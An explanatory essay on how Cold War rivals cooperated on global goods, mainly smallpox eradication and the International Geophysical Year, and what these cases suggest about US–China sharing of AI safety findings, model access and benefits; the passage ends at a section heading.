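# How rival powers have cooperated on global goods, and whether advanced AI could be shared the same way

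## Why rivals cooperate at all, and what sharing AI could mean

Rival powers are states that compete for security and influence and treat each other's gains as a possible threat, but they still cooperate on some matters. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox, took part in the International Geophysical Year (a worldwide programme of research on the Earth and its surroundings in 1957 and 1958) and agreed to keep Antarctica for science. The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI) today, which raises the question of whether they could cooperate in a similar way to make AI safe or spread its benefits. Governments have only recently begun to discuss the topic. It first came up at a meeting of the two presidents in 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals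 Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons for rivals to cooperate on a strategic technology. First, they may face a risk that no state can manage alone, which is why the United States and China have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Second, a leading country may share a device or method because it is safer if its rival has it too. Third, states accept rules that make each of them more predictable. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Fourth, some projects cost too much for one country, such as the International Space Station or the experimental fusion reactor ITER. Scientists and companies also have reasons that have little to do with geopolitics, such as when the best colleague for a problem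 lives in the rival country.

Cooperation is still hard to achieve because each country would rather let the others contribute, and each may fear what its rival will do with the gains it receives. Economists have mostly studied the reluctance to contribute, while scholars of international relations have mostly studied the fear of a rival's gains.

### Global public goods

A global public good benefits all countries once it exists, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains the idea with star-gazing, since one person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from another's and nobody can stop other people from looking up. A world without smallpox has both properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts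 public goods with three other kinds. The owner of a private good, such as an oil reserve, can keep others out, and using the good depletes it. Access to a club good, such as a satellite network, can also be restricted, but an additional user leaves no less for the rest. Ocean fish are a common good because nobody can be kept from fishing, and each catch leaves fewer fish for everyone else.

A country that pays nothing towards a public good still benefits from it, so each country has a reason to wait for others to pay. Economists call this free-riding. A national government deals with it by taxing everyone, but no world government can tax states, so countries have to contribute to global public goods voluntarily.

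According to Barrett, a country may voluntarily supply a global good by itself if the good is worth more to that country than the full cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 10 and is worth 12 to one country, 4 to another and 3 to a third. The first country will probably pay for the whole project, since it still comes out 2 ahead. If the project is worth only 6 to the first country, no country will pay for it alone, even though it is worth 13 to the three together, so they have to agree on how to share the cost. Barrett gives the polio vaccine as an example of the first case, because the United States alone had reason enough to develop it, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of the second.

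How separate efforts combine also matters. Economists had usually added them up, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines the result. If one resident of a block of flats leaves the street door open, burglars can get in however careful the other residents are. A global weakest-link good exists only if every country does its part, so the result depends on the least capable or least willing country. With a best-shot good, the largest contribution determines the result. If one of a group of friends looks up the time of the last train and tells the others, nobody else needs to look it up. A published discovery works the same way among countries. Given efforts of 5, 5 and 1, the result is 11 if they are added up, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule.

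Hirshleifer found that free-riding does less damage to weakest-link goods than to goods where contributions add up, and more damage to best-shot goods. Countries can't leave a weakest-link good to others, because any one of them can make it fail, but they can all wait for someone else to supply a best-shot good, because one success is enough. Even so, a weakest-link good can fail if a country is willing to do its part but lacks the means. Barrett expects that where countries differ widely, some will have to compensate others for helping to supply the good.

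### Relative gains

A state's relative gains are what it gains compared with its rival. Realists in international relations, who start from the absence of any authority above states, hold that governments have to watch relative gains because a partner may later become an enemy. Joseph Grieco's much-cited 1988 version of this claim is that a state will turn down an arrangement that would bring it large gains if it expects its partners to gain more. Lieshout (1992) examines this version in *Neo-institutional realism*.

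An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a state values a project as follows:

*value = own net gain − w × rival's net gain*

The weight *w* measures how much the state minds its rival's gains. At *w* = 0 it considers only its own gains, and at *w* = 1 it counts every gain to the rival as an equal loss to itself. If *w* = 0.5 and a project brings each side a net gain of 6, the state values the project at 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 and joins. If the rival can also put the results to military use, which raises its gain to 15, the value falls to 6 − 0.5 × 15 = −1.5. The state then refuses, even though its own gain is still 6. At this weight, it refuses whenever the rival's gain exceeds 12.

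Grieco's own formula instead takes the state's gain and subtracts a coefficient *k* times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own. The two versions always give the same answer on whether to join if *w* = *k*/(1 + *k*), so a *w* of 0.5 matches a *k* of 1. Lieshout tries Grieco's formula with *k* = 0.7 on gains of 25 for the state and 60 for its partner. The value is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state joins even though its partner gains more than twice as much, which is a milder result than Grieco's prose suggests.

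Lieshout has a more serious objection, which is that Grieco leaves out what happens if the state refuses. If refusing exposes both sides to a danger, the state may join despite the rival's larger gain. In the earlier invented example, the project brings the state 6 and its rival 15, measured from today's position. If an epidemic will leave each side 4 worse off without the project, refusing is worth −4 − 0.5 × (−4) = −2 to the state. Joining is worth −1.5, so the state joins even though it dislikes the rival's gain.

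The number of countries matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, used a formal model to show that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less with more than two competitors. Roughly, a state that stays out to deny its rival something also falls behind everyone who joined. Snidal found that even between two states the effect is much weaker unless they were already in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a later exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. The dispute is mostly about a world of many states. Snidal grants that relative gains can be a real obstacle between two rivals, which is the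 situation closest to the Cold War and to AI today.

### Parallel action and joint work

How much a rival stands to gain from cooperating depends partly on how closely the two sides work together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge a common aim but pursue it independently, from collaboration, or joint work, in which they pursue it together. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement affirming that they meant to guide AI towards good uses. The statement counts as coordination because it set up no common project. The testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, ran together was joint work.

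Joint work usually exposes more than separate work. Bucknall and colleagues see four risks in cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor (a concealed way in) in shared software. Two governments that each test their own models against the same published standard need not reveal much to each other or let the other's engineers near their systems, but they also learn less from each other.

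### What "sharing AI" can mean

People who call for sharing AI may mean very different things. At least six are worth treating separately, because they are different kinds of good and not all of them can be taken back once shared.

| What the giver shares | What the recipient gets | Kind of good | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Methods and results for testing AI systems or making them safer | Public, once published | No |
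| Incident warnings | Notice that a system has failed or that someone has misused it | Public, or club if only members receive it | No, but it can stop sending them |
| Access to models | Use of a model that stays on the provider's computers | Club | Yes |
| Computing power | Chips, or time on someone else's | Private | Time yes, delivered chips hardly |
| Model weights | The trained parameters that make up the model itself | Public, once published | No |
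| Income | Money or a stake in AI companies | Private | Future payments only |

AI safety work, which includes safety findings and incident warnings, is research, testing and agreed practice meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Rivals have reason to share these findings and warnings because one rival's accident can hurt everyone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) hold that sharing much of what safety researchers learn is often in every party's interest and gives away little or no competitive advantage. Their paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. That exception may be large, because some safety measures also make systems more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues note. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement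 learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves both its performance and its safety. Sharing such a finding increases what the rival gains, as the military spillover did in the example above.

Incident warnings look easier to share, because a warning can describe a failure without explaining how to build the system that failed. Bengio and colleagues list shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as one of their priorities. But countries first need to agree on what counts as an incident, as Bucknall and colleagues note, and on who tells whom.

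The other four items come under AI benefit sharing, which means giving other countries access to AI models, computing power, skills or the income from AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort the options into resources for developing AI (computing power, data, training methods and skilled people), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) observe that AI governance lacks systematic ways to share these benefits.

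Dennis and colleagues count publishing a model's weights as a form of access, but for relations between rivals it is better treated separately. A company that lets foreigners use its model over the internet can monitor what they do and cut them off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run and modify the model, including by removing its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues stress that the risks spread across borders and cannot be reversed. They estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind frontier models, the most capable at a given time.

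AI safety therefore involves more than one kind of public good. A new method for testing models is a best-shot good, since one laboratory can find it and publish it for all. Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation is closer to a weakest-link good, because a single developer who releases the model's weights undoes everyone else's restraint.

### Six conditions for cooperation

Six conditions might explain why rivals cooperated: they could check on each other, the subject carried little military risk, taking part brought prestige, they could keep the project separate from their secrets, an international body acted as an intermediary, and the project cost little for what it achieved. Each condition needs to be defined strictly enough that a real case could fail to meet it. If rivals cooperated even though a condition was absent, that condition was not necessary for cooperation.

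*Verifiability* means that each side can check, by means both accept, that the other is doing what it agreed to do. The condition holds if those checks would catch any breach big enough to matter without revealing secrets that either side values more than the agreement. It fails if a government has only its rival's word, or if the only adequate inspection is one that neither side would allow. The condition does not apply to projects that involve no promise anyone could profit from breaking.

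*Low dual-use risk.* Dual-use technology can serve both civilian and military or otherwise harmful purposes. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. The risk is still low if what the rival receives would add little to its military power, or if converting it to military use would be slow and easy to see. Vaynman and Volpe judge how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart by physical appearance, whether civilian and military versions share a development path, how users deploy them, and how quickly the technology can be converted. A warship looks different from a freighter, for example, but some germs with both peaceful and military uses are too small to see.

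*Separability* is how far a state can cut off the shared part of a project from the parts it wants to keep secret. The condition holds if foreign partners or inspectors can do their work without learning much about anything else. Dual-use risk, by contrast, concerns what a rival could do with the thing it receives. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors at a civilian nuclear plant learn little about a country's other forces. Inspectors at a drone factory, however, may see the production base for many kinds of military drones.

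These three conditions are linked. The harder it is to tell peaceful from military use, the more inspection a state needs, and the lower the separability, the more each inspection reveals. Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapon technologies. Long-range ballistic missiles, which are distinctive and have few uses, posed few such problems for arms control. Almost no agreements emerged for technologies such as drones and cyber weapons, which are widely used and whose peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart. Nuclear technology fell in between. Its peaceful and military uses look alike, but states keep it separate from most other activities, so they could accept intrusive inspections. This evidence is about limits on weapons, however, and may apply only partly to joint research or gifts of technology. Vaynman and Volpe also don't claim that technology alone determines the outcome.

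*Prestige* is the hardest of the six to identify, because governments claim credit for almost everything. It counts as present only if taking part raised a government's standing at home or abroad, or staying away would have damaged it. Records from the time must also show that the people deciding cared about this, and later speeches are not enough. And the prestige must come from cooperating, because the prestige of beating a rival to an achievement is a reason to compete.

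A *host organisation* is the international body through which rivals cooperate, such as the World Health Organization for smallpox. The condition holds if both rivals work through the body and it does more than host meetings and lend its name. It must do part of the job itself, for example by employing staff, collecting data or sending out inspectors, so that neither state has to work under the other's direction.

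*Low cost relative to benefit* holds if each rival's own benefit exceeds the value of the money, people and equipment it contributes. Losses of security belong under dual-use risk and separability, and counting them here too would make the other conditions redundant. Barrett's stricter test requires one country's benefit to exceed the entire cost of the project. If a project passes, that country would have reason to fund it even if everyone else refused.

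## Smallpox eradication, 1958 to 1980

Smallpox was a viral disease that spread directly from person to person, and its most common form killed about a third of the people who caught it. In 1967 it infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people. By 1977 an international campaign had eliminated it. The Soviet Union gave most of the donated vaccine, and the United States gave more money than any other country. Both worked through the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations.

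The fullest account is the WHO's official history, *Smallpox and its eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988). Its five authors include Donald A. Henderson, the American doctor who ran the campaign, and Ivan Ladnyi, a Soviet colleague, so it is not a detached account. For *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), the historian Erez Manela went through American government files and the WHO's archive and found a more fragile relationship between the superpowers than Henderson remembered.

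### The Soviet proposal

The Soviet Union withdrew from the WHO in 1948, complaining that too little of the organisation's money reached Eastern Europe. It came back under Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted "peaceful coexistence" with the West. In May 1958 it sent its first delegation to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, held that year in Minneapolis. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, began by quoting Thomas Jefferson and then proposed that the WHO rid the world of smallpox.

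Zhdanov's case rested largely on cost. Compulsory vaccination had stopped smallpox from spreading inside the Soviet Union by 1936, but travellers kept bringing it back from Afghanistan and Iran. Manela speaks of hundreds of imported cases a year, while Fenner and colleagues count 537 between 1950 and 1957, or about 67 a year. Countries without smallpox had to keep vaccinating as long as it survived elsewhere, and Zhdanov reasoned that one joint campaign would cost less than vaccinating indefinitely. He thought the campaign would take ten years. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which tolerates heat.

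The World Health Assembly asked for a study in 1958 and approved the campaign unanimously in 1959, but it provided almost no money. The WHO's director-general had estimated that vaccinating the 977 million people living in affected areas would cost $97.7 million. The WHO planned to spend $190,640 on smallpox in 1960. One medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field had to cover much of Africa, Asia and South America.

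The campaign could not get far without the United States, the WHO's largest donor, which since 1955 had been committed to a WHO campaign against malaria. The Soviet Union had no role in the malaria campaign. Soviet officials suspected it was a way to extend American influence, and Manela thinks they had good reason to. American officials thought that if the Soviet Union wanted to cooperate on health, it could help with malaria. Both countries had an interest in ending smallpox throughout these years, but that was not enough to make them work together.

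### Why Washington changed its mind

By the early 1960s the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, the insecticide it relied on. Smallpox looked easier because no insect or animal carried it and an effective vaccine already existed. In 1962 several American public health experts told the government's international health office that smallpox was the best candidate for eradication.

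The White House took up the idea in 1965. The Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted to show a commitment to international cooperation, which the United Nations had made its theme for the year. On 18 May, while the World Health Assembly was meeting, Johnson declared that the United States was ready to work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975. Manela concludes that eradicating smallpox appealed to Johnson and his advisers because it was relatively cheap and uncontroversial. At home, officials defended health aid on other grounds, with one arguing that disease and poverty bred communism, so treating the poor was a way to win the Cold War.

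Both governments therefore seem to have wanted prestige from the campaign, though the evidence is better for the United States. Manela uses White House papers from the weeks when Johnson's staff prepared his decision. For the Soviet side, Manela relies on WHO records, published Soviet writings and other historians' work. The claim that Moscow wanted to seize the initiative from the Americans is plausible, but it is not based on records of what Soviet leaders said to each other.

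Johnson's promise left open who would pay. Marcolino Candau, the WHO's director-general, was a malaria specialist who feared that a second failed eradication would ruin the organisation's reputation. His proposed budget for 1967 included $2.4 million for smallpox, which raised the total by 16 per cent, and he offered to cut the smallpox money when rich countries complained. The United States and France tried to cap the budget at a lower level, only a year after Johnson's announcement. Developing countries outvoted them, and the budget won its two-thirds majority by a few votes, the narrowest margin for any budget in the WHO's history.

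*Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the health analyst Nellie Bristol for the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the United States with leading the intensified campaign that followed. That fairly describes the staffing and much of the funding, but the campaign got its first real budget because countries that still had smallpox voted for it against American wishes.

### Ten years in the field

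The intensified campaign began on 1 January 1967, when smallpox still circulated continuously in 31 countries or territories. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in each. Field teams soon found that smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had thought, and that they could often stop an outbreak by finding cases early and vaccinating the people around them. With this method, which the WHO called surveillance and containment, the campaign did not have to vaccinate nearly everyone on Earth.

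Seventeen of the 21 countries in the west and central African programme were free of smallpox within two years. Brazil followed in 1971, and Indonesia and Afghanistan in 1972. Refugees carried the disease back into Bangladesh after its war of independence, and the WHO did not stop transmission there or in India until 1975. Civil war then helped spread smallpox from Ethiopia into Somalia. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered.

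The superpowers mostly divided the work. The United States provided nearly all the foreign help for west and central Africa, including the vaccine, while the Soviet Union sent vaccine to parts of Africa and to several Asian countries, including India. Henderson's unit in Geneva connected these efforts. The superpowers also did some of the work together. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of specimens from the field, and experts from five countries, including both superpowers, wrote a common manual for producing and testing vaccine.

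The WHO also gave Henderson the use of both countries' embassies. American and Soviet diplomats pressed health officials who were slow to cooperate, and each side could reach governments that distrusted the other. Henderson told VOA (2009), the American government's international broadcaster, that Somalia was hiding cases and that the campaign learned of them from the Russian embassy. In this case the rivalry helped, because one side had contacts that the other lacked.

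### How the two sides settled disputes

The first dispute was over Henderson's appointment. Soviet officials objected that the campaign had been their idea and that a Russian should lead it. The WHO chose an American partly because its senior officials expected the project to fail and wanted the United States to take responsibility for it. In May 1967 Henderson asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, whether the Soviet Union would keep supplying vaccine. Venediktov replied that the Soviets had "checked [him] out", had found him an honest scientist and would give their full support. This account of the meeting is Henderson's own, but the Soviet Union did keep supplying vaccine.

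The Soviet Union also wanted more of its own people in the programme. CSIS reports that Henderson went to Moscow to help review the candidates. The Soviet government could then nominate people, while Henderson had a say in whether they were competent.

Vaccine quality could have caused a more serious quarrel, because some Soviet batches were substandard. In some ways an ineffective dose is worse than none, because health workers will count the recipient as protected. When the WHO accepted the first Soviet gift in 1958, its executive board told the director-general to make sure that any donated vaccine was of acceptable quality. After 1967 the smallpox staff applied this rule to all vaccine used in WHO-supported programmes, even when one country gave it directly to another.

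A 1967 survey found that much of the vaccine from developing countries, and some from industrialised ones, fell below international standards. Fenner and colleagues describe how two WHO reference laboratories then tested batches from many producers. Moscow probably found it easier to accept tests that applied to everyone than a complaint from Washington about Soviet vaccine. Henderson worked with Venediktov to improve quality controls in Soviet production and kept the matter out of public view. In a confidential 1968 memorandum, Henderson told a WHO colleague that such problems could be "resolved quietly and effectively" and that staff should not discuss them openly.

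Henderson later recalled only one real failure in the collaboration. Ladnyi insisted that the official history leave out the "final inch", a motto that campaign staff had taken from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela suspects that Henderson made the relationship sound smoother than it was, but the quarrels Manela documents did not stop either country from contributing.

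One reason may be that foreign policy leaders paid little attention. After approving the campaign, neither the Kremlin nor the White House showed much lasting interest in it, and health officials could deal with each other directly. David Sencer, head of the American Communicable Disease Center (now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), sent staff and money to Bangladesh with few questions from his superiors. Manela also points out that the campaign offered little leverage over poorer countries, unlike food aid, which Johnson had tried to use that way.

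The WHO also made it easier for the superpowers to share credit. Manela argues that neither would have been willing to concede the achievement to the other, but both could let the WHO have it. Henderson was careful to say publicly that the Soviet Union had started the campaign. The arrangement worked even though the WHO was often reluctant to host the campaign. Many of its regional officials thought the money would be better spent on basic health services, and the American government continued to pay Henderson's salary.

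### How the WHO checked that smallpox was gone

No country could safely stop vaccinating until it trusted that smallpox was gone everywhere else. Official reports were not enough, because some governments suppressed news of cases. The disease had become endemic again in Iran in 1970 and in Iraq in 1971, for example, but the WHO did not know this for certain until 1972.

Smallpox was unusually hard to hide from a determined search. It produced a distinctive rash, people without symptoms did not pass it on, nobody carried the virus for years, and it had no known animal host. Searchers could show villagers a picture of the rash and ask whether they had seen anyone with it. In India they went from house to house. Henderson told VOA that after the third national search they could reach 90 per cent of the country's houses in ten days. A reward encouraged people to come forward. In the last phase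 it was $1,000, according to StrategyPage, a military affairs website.

The WHO then arranged for outsiders to check the results. From 1973 it sent international commissions of scientists to formerly endemic areas at least two years after the last known case. They had to decide whether the local health service would have detected smallpox if it had still been there. This was a better test than asking whether anyone had reported a case, because a health service with poor surveillance could miss cases. Fenner and colleagues count 22 commissions, which visited 63 countries. The WHO deliberately appointed some scientists who doubted that eradication had succeeded.

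In early 1974, Indonesia told its visitors that they could go anywhere, read any record and question anyone about smallpox. Most countries that came later followed its example. They gave up little, because searching for people with a rash does not require access to military bases or industrial secrets. They also stood to gain, since other countries would stop treating their travellers as a danger.

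Some countries were harder to inspect. For political and practical reasons, the WHO could not send the usual commissions to South Africa, Namibia or Southern Rhodesia, so it relied on reports by its own consultants and by members of the Global Commission, which oversaw the whole process. China was outside the WHO until 1972. According to Chinese scholars, it treated its last smallpox patient in 1961. But Fenner and colleagues note that China and the Horn of Africa were the last places to supply the detailed information the WHO needed. Where foreign staff had limited access, the Global Commission asked for special studies or accepted other evidence it found satisfactory.

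The Global Commission declared smallpox eradicated in December 1979. A Google Arts & Culture photograph of its members shows Soviet, American and Chinese scientists together, including Henderson. The World Health Assembly endorsed the finding in May 1980.

This checking mainly targeted the countries where smallpox had been circulating. The superpowers had much less need to inspect each other, because neither had made the other a promise it could gain by breaking. Everyone would have noticed if the Soviet Union had stopped sending vaccine, and a laboratory could have detected bad vaccine.

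### Doses, money and who came out ahead

Accounts of the Soviet contribution differ because the Soviet Union gave vaccine by two routes. From 1958 to 1979 it gave about 1.4 billion doses directly to individual countries, the figure CSIS reports. It also gave vaccine through a WHO fund. According to the history by Fenner and colleagues, 27 countries gave the fund 407 million doses between 1967 and 1979, more than 60 per cent of them Soviet. Manela uses the same history's count through 1984, which attributes 298 million of 465 million doses to the Soviet Union. Together, the two routes come to nearly 1.7 billion Soviet doses. The United States gave about 190 million, almost all directly.

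Manela compares the 1.7 billion Soviet doses with roughly two billion used in the whole campaign. That total probably leaves out vaccine that affected countries made for themselves, because the two superpowers' direct gifts and the WHO fund alone add up to 2.06 billion doses. By 1971, laboratories in the endemic regions were making about 250 million doses a year. The Soviet Union therefore supplied about four-fifths of the donated vaccine, but a smaller share of all the vaccine that people received.

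Foreign aid for the campaign came to $98 million between 1967 and 1979, and the endemic countries spent roughly $200 million. The official accounts list contributions of $24.97 million from the United States and $8.8 million from the Soviet Union. The Soviet figure is low because donors mostly valued vaccine at $10 to $16 per thousand doses, when it cost industrialised countries $30 to $40 to make. At that higher price, the 1.7 billion Soviet doses would be worth $51 million to $68 million, at least twice the American contribution. The comparison is rough because the 1.7 billion includes doses from before 1967, while the American figure starts in that year.

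The sources differ more widely on what smallpox was costing the United States, which had no cases of its own. CSIS puts the cost of control at $15 million to $20 million a year. Fenner and colleagues cite a detailed study that found a total of $150.2 million for 1968: $92.8 million for vaccination, $41.7 million for work lost to vaccination and its side effects, $14.5 million for checks on international traffic, and $1.2 million for treatment of complications, disability and deaths. The 1968 estimate is the better basis because it is itemised. CSIS gives no breakdown of its lower figure, which may cover only part of what government spent.

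How quickly the American contribution paid for itself depends on which figures one uses:

| American outlay | Yearly cost of smallpox to the United States | Time to recover the outlay |
|---|---|---|
| $24.97 million (Fenner and colleagues) | $150.2 million, all costs | 61 days |
| $24.97 million (Fenner and colleagues) | $108 million, medical services and traffic checks only | 84 days |
| $32 million (CSIS) | $150.2 million, all costs | 78 days |
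| $32 million (CSIS) | $15 million to $20 million (CSIS) | 1.6 to 2.1 years |

The best estimate is about two months, counting from when the United States no longer had to pay these costs. CSIS's larger figure for U.S. spending may include some U.S. payments to the WHO's regular budget, which the $24.97 million leaves out.

The official history's own figures do not support the well-known claim, which it also repeats, that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days. That would require American savings of about $350 million a year, which is the history's estimate for all industrialised countries together. Someone may have divided the American contribution by the wrong total.

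Smallpox cost the world at least $1.35 billion in 1967, mostly in the lost earnings of people who died in developing countries. One year without the disease was worth about four and a half times what the whole eradication campaign cost. CSIS puts the campaign's benefits at 400 times its costs, but such ratios depend heavily on how many future years one counts and whether the costs include the endemic countries' own spending.

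Scott Barrett, quoted by CSIS, calls smallpox eradication "one of the greatest achievements of international cooperation". It also passes Barrett's stricter test. The United States could have paid the campaign's full cost, about $298 million, and still profited, because it would have recovered the money in two years.

The campaign was short of money until the end. In February 1976, when the only known cases in the world were in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that the money for Ethiopia's programme would run out in April or May. Fenner and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shortage. Governments plan in blocks of three to five years, and patients are more grateful for a cure than healthy people are for prevention. The failed campaign against malaria had also made donors wary, and it led UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to refuse to support another eradication campaign.

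American money alone would not have been enough in any case. Eradication is a weakest-link good, so every endemic country had to let vaccinators in and search for its own cases. More than 150,000 health workers took part, most of them local. Some used force. Manela describes night raids in India in which teams held people down and vaccinated them, though such force was not typical.

### The Soviet weapon and the remaining virus

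The Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a biological weapon while it was helping to eradicate the disease. Manela reports this in a single sentence, citing a memoir by Ken Alibek, who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a history by Jonathan Tucker. Smallpox eradication is otherwise an appealing example of cooperation with low dual-use risk, because a vaccine protects people and is of little use for attacking them.

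The United States and the Soviet Union were somewhat suspicious of each other. Moscow and Atlanta were the campaign's main research centres. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, the Russian virologist Lev Sandakhchiev recalls that during the collaboration both countries feared such research could be used in weapons.

Whether this undermines the claim of low dual-use risk depends on what the two countries shared. The vaccine contained a related virus, so donated doses did not supply anyone with smallpox virus. Techniques for finding patients and vaccinating their neighbours had little military value. Specimens from patients were more sensitive because they could contain smallpox virus, and they went to laboratories in both countries. Manela does not say whether any reached the weapons programme.

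The campaign's success also made smallpox more dangerous as a weapon. While countries vaccinated routinely, their populations had a good deal of immunity. Once they stopped, each new generation grew up without protection. A state that kept the virus after eradication could therefore do more harm with it than before, even if it had learned nothing from its partners.

The WHO's inspections could not have uncovered the Soviet weapons programme, because commissions looked for patients in places where smallpox had recently circulated and did not look for laboratories. High separability made it easy for Moscow both to take part and to keep the weapons work hidden. The risk was therefore low for most of what the two sides exchanged, but not for smallpox as a subject. Cooperating did not help the weapons programme much, but American officials could not infer from the cooperation that no such programme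 existed.

The United States and Russia, the two countries that did most to eradicate smallpox, both still hold stocks of the virus. In *From Russia without love*, an undated trade-press article, Henderson argues that they should have destroyed their stocks years ago and dismisses the supposed research value as "pure wishful thinking". He blames the Russians for first undermining the effort to destroy the stocks, although the American government had become reluctant too, according to the article. Sandakhchiev argued for caution before destroying the last stocks.

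The difficulty is partly that the destruction of virus stocks is much harder to verify than the eradication of the disease. Searchers could recognise smallpox on a person's face, but no inspector can prove that a government has not kept a vial. A country that destroyed its stock would have to trust that its rival had done the same, and the Soviet programme is a strong reason to withhold that trust.

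### How Chinese scholars read the case

The Soviet-American campaign has drawn interest in China as a possible model for relations with the United States. Liu, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese military's Naval Medical University examined it for lessons on sharing vaccines against COVID-19 and other diseases (*Ethical Dilemmas in Global Vaccine Cooperation and Countermeasures*, 2022).

They see the rivalry mainly as an obstacle. In their account, the superpowers fought over influence and ideology throughout the campaign, and cooperation succeeded because doctors and mid-level officials on both sides shared a scientific outlook. These specialists agreed first, and political leaders came to agree later. Manela, on whom they draw heavily, also stresses the role of specialists but argues that the rivalry helped produce the campaign, because competing in poorer countries led the superpowers to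 take an interest in them.

Liu and colleagues go further than the evidence in one place, where they attribute to American officials the idea that the campaign would "enlist the Soviets to assist in their own demise". The words are Manela's own description of how hard-line anti-communists could have justified working with Moscow.

They recommend strengthening the WHO, improving the exchange of information about epidemics between major powers, and bringing medical experts from different countries together more often. They also want developing countries to have a larger role, citing the votes that secured the smallpox budget in 1966. They present China as the responsible power in global health and accuse some Western politicians of a narrow view of security. They do not discuss the Soviet smallpox weapon, although a government deciding whether to trust a rival would need to consider it more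 than any other part of the story.

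## The International Geophysical Year, 1957 to 1958

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a worldwide research programme that lasted eighteen months, from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. Its organisers chose this period because they expected the Sun to be unusually active. Participants recorded weather, earthquakes, gravity, glaciers, cosmic rays, the aurora and the Earth's magnetic field. They used common methods and often took readings on the same days so they could compare results worldwide. They also built stations in Antarctica, which prepared the way for the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

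Sixty-seven countries took part, by the usual count. Estimates of the number of scientists range from 60,000 in *Communicating Science in the Sputnik Era* (Walsh, 2001) to about 300,000 in *Sixtieth anniversary of the International Geophysical Year (1957–2017)* (Lyubovtseva, Gvishiani and colleagues, 2020). The two superpowers contributed the most. *Aspects of the Soviet IGY* (Bulkeley, 2008), a history based on Russian and other archives, counts 2,456 fixed stations, of which the United States ran 558 and the Soviet Union 223, together just under a third.

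### A programme run by scientists

The International Geophysical Year began as a proposal for a third Polar Year, which Lloyd Berkner made on 5 April 1950 at a dinner at the home of the American physicist James Van Allen. In the first two Polar Years, in 1882–83 and 1932–33, several countries had coordinated their observations of the Arctic. The Danish meteorologist Johannes Egedal then argued for measurements all over the Earth, and later proposed the new name. Walsh notes that national academies showed little enthusiasm until the organisers widened the subject in this way.

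No government had a seat on the committee that ran the International Geophysical Year. The International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific organisations, set up the committee in 1952. It was known by its French initials, CSAGI, and its president was the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman, with Berkner as vice-president. CSAGI set the programme and the methods, but a committee in each country chose its own projects and found the money, so governments still mattered a great deal. The Soviet organisers, for example, took their biggest problems directly to the Central Committee of the Communist Party.

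No Soviet scientists attended any of the early meetings. Their Academy of Sciences barely took part in the scientific unions, and relations worsened when the International Astronomical Union cancelled a congress in Leningrad, citing the Korean War. Bulkeley dates the first verifiable invitation to September 1952. Most senior figures in the Academy seem to have avoided taking a position until after Stalin died in March 1953, and the Academy accepted only a year after that. Bulkeley sees the decision as part of a wider opening of Soviet foreign policy, which also led the country to join UNESCO.

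The Soviet programme then came close to failing. Directors of scientific institutes spent IGY money on other things, about 50 stations were not ready in time, and the expected cost rose from 13 million roubles to about 25 million. In an internal report from late 1957, the organisers complained that Party officials had not appreciated the risk to national prestige. They evidently expected this argument to persuade the Party, but the complaint also suggests that concern for prestige had not yet led the Party to spend enough.

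The network worked well even before the official opening. On 24 June 1957 a Soviet observatory saw the first signs of a major solar flare. Its parent institute suggested an alert to the World Warning Center at Fort Belvoir, an American army base outside Washington. The centre called one the next day, and stations around the world stepped up their observations while the Sun stayed active.

### The World Data Centers

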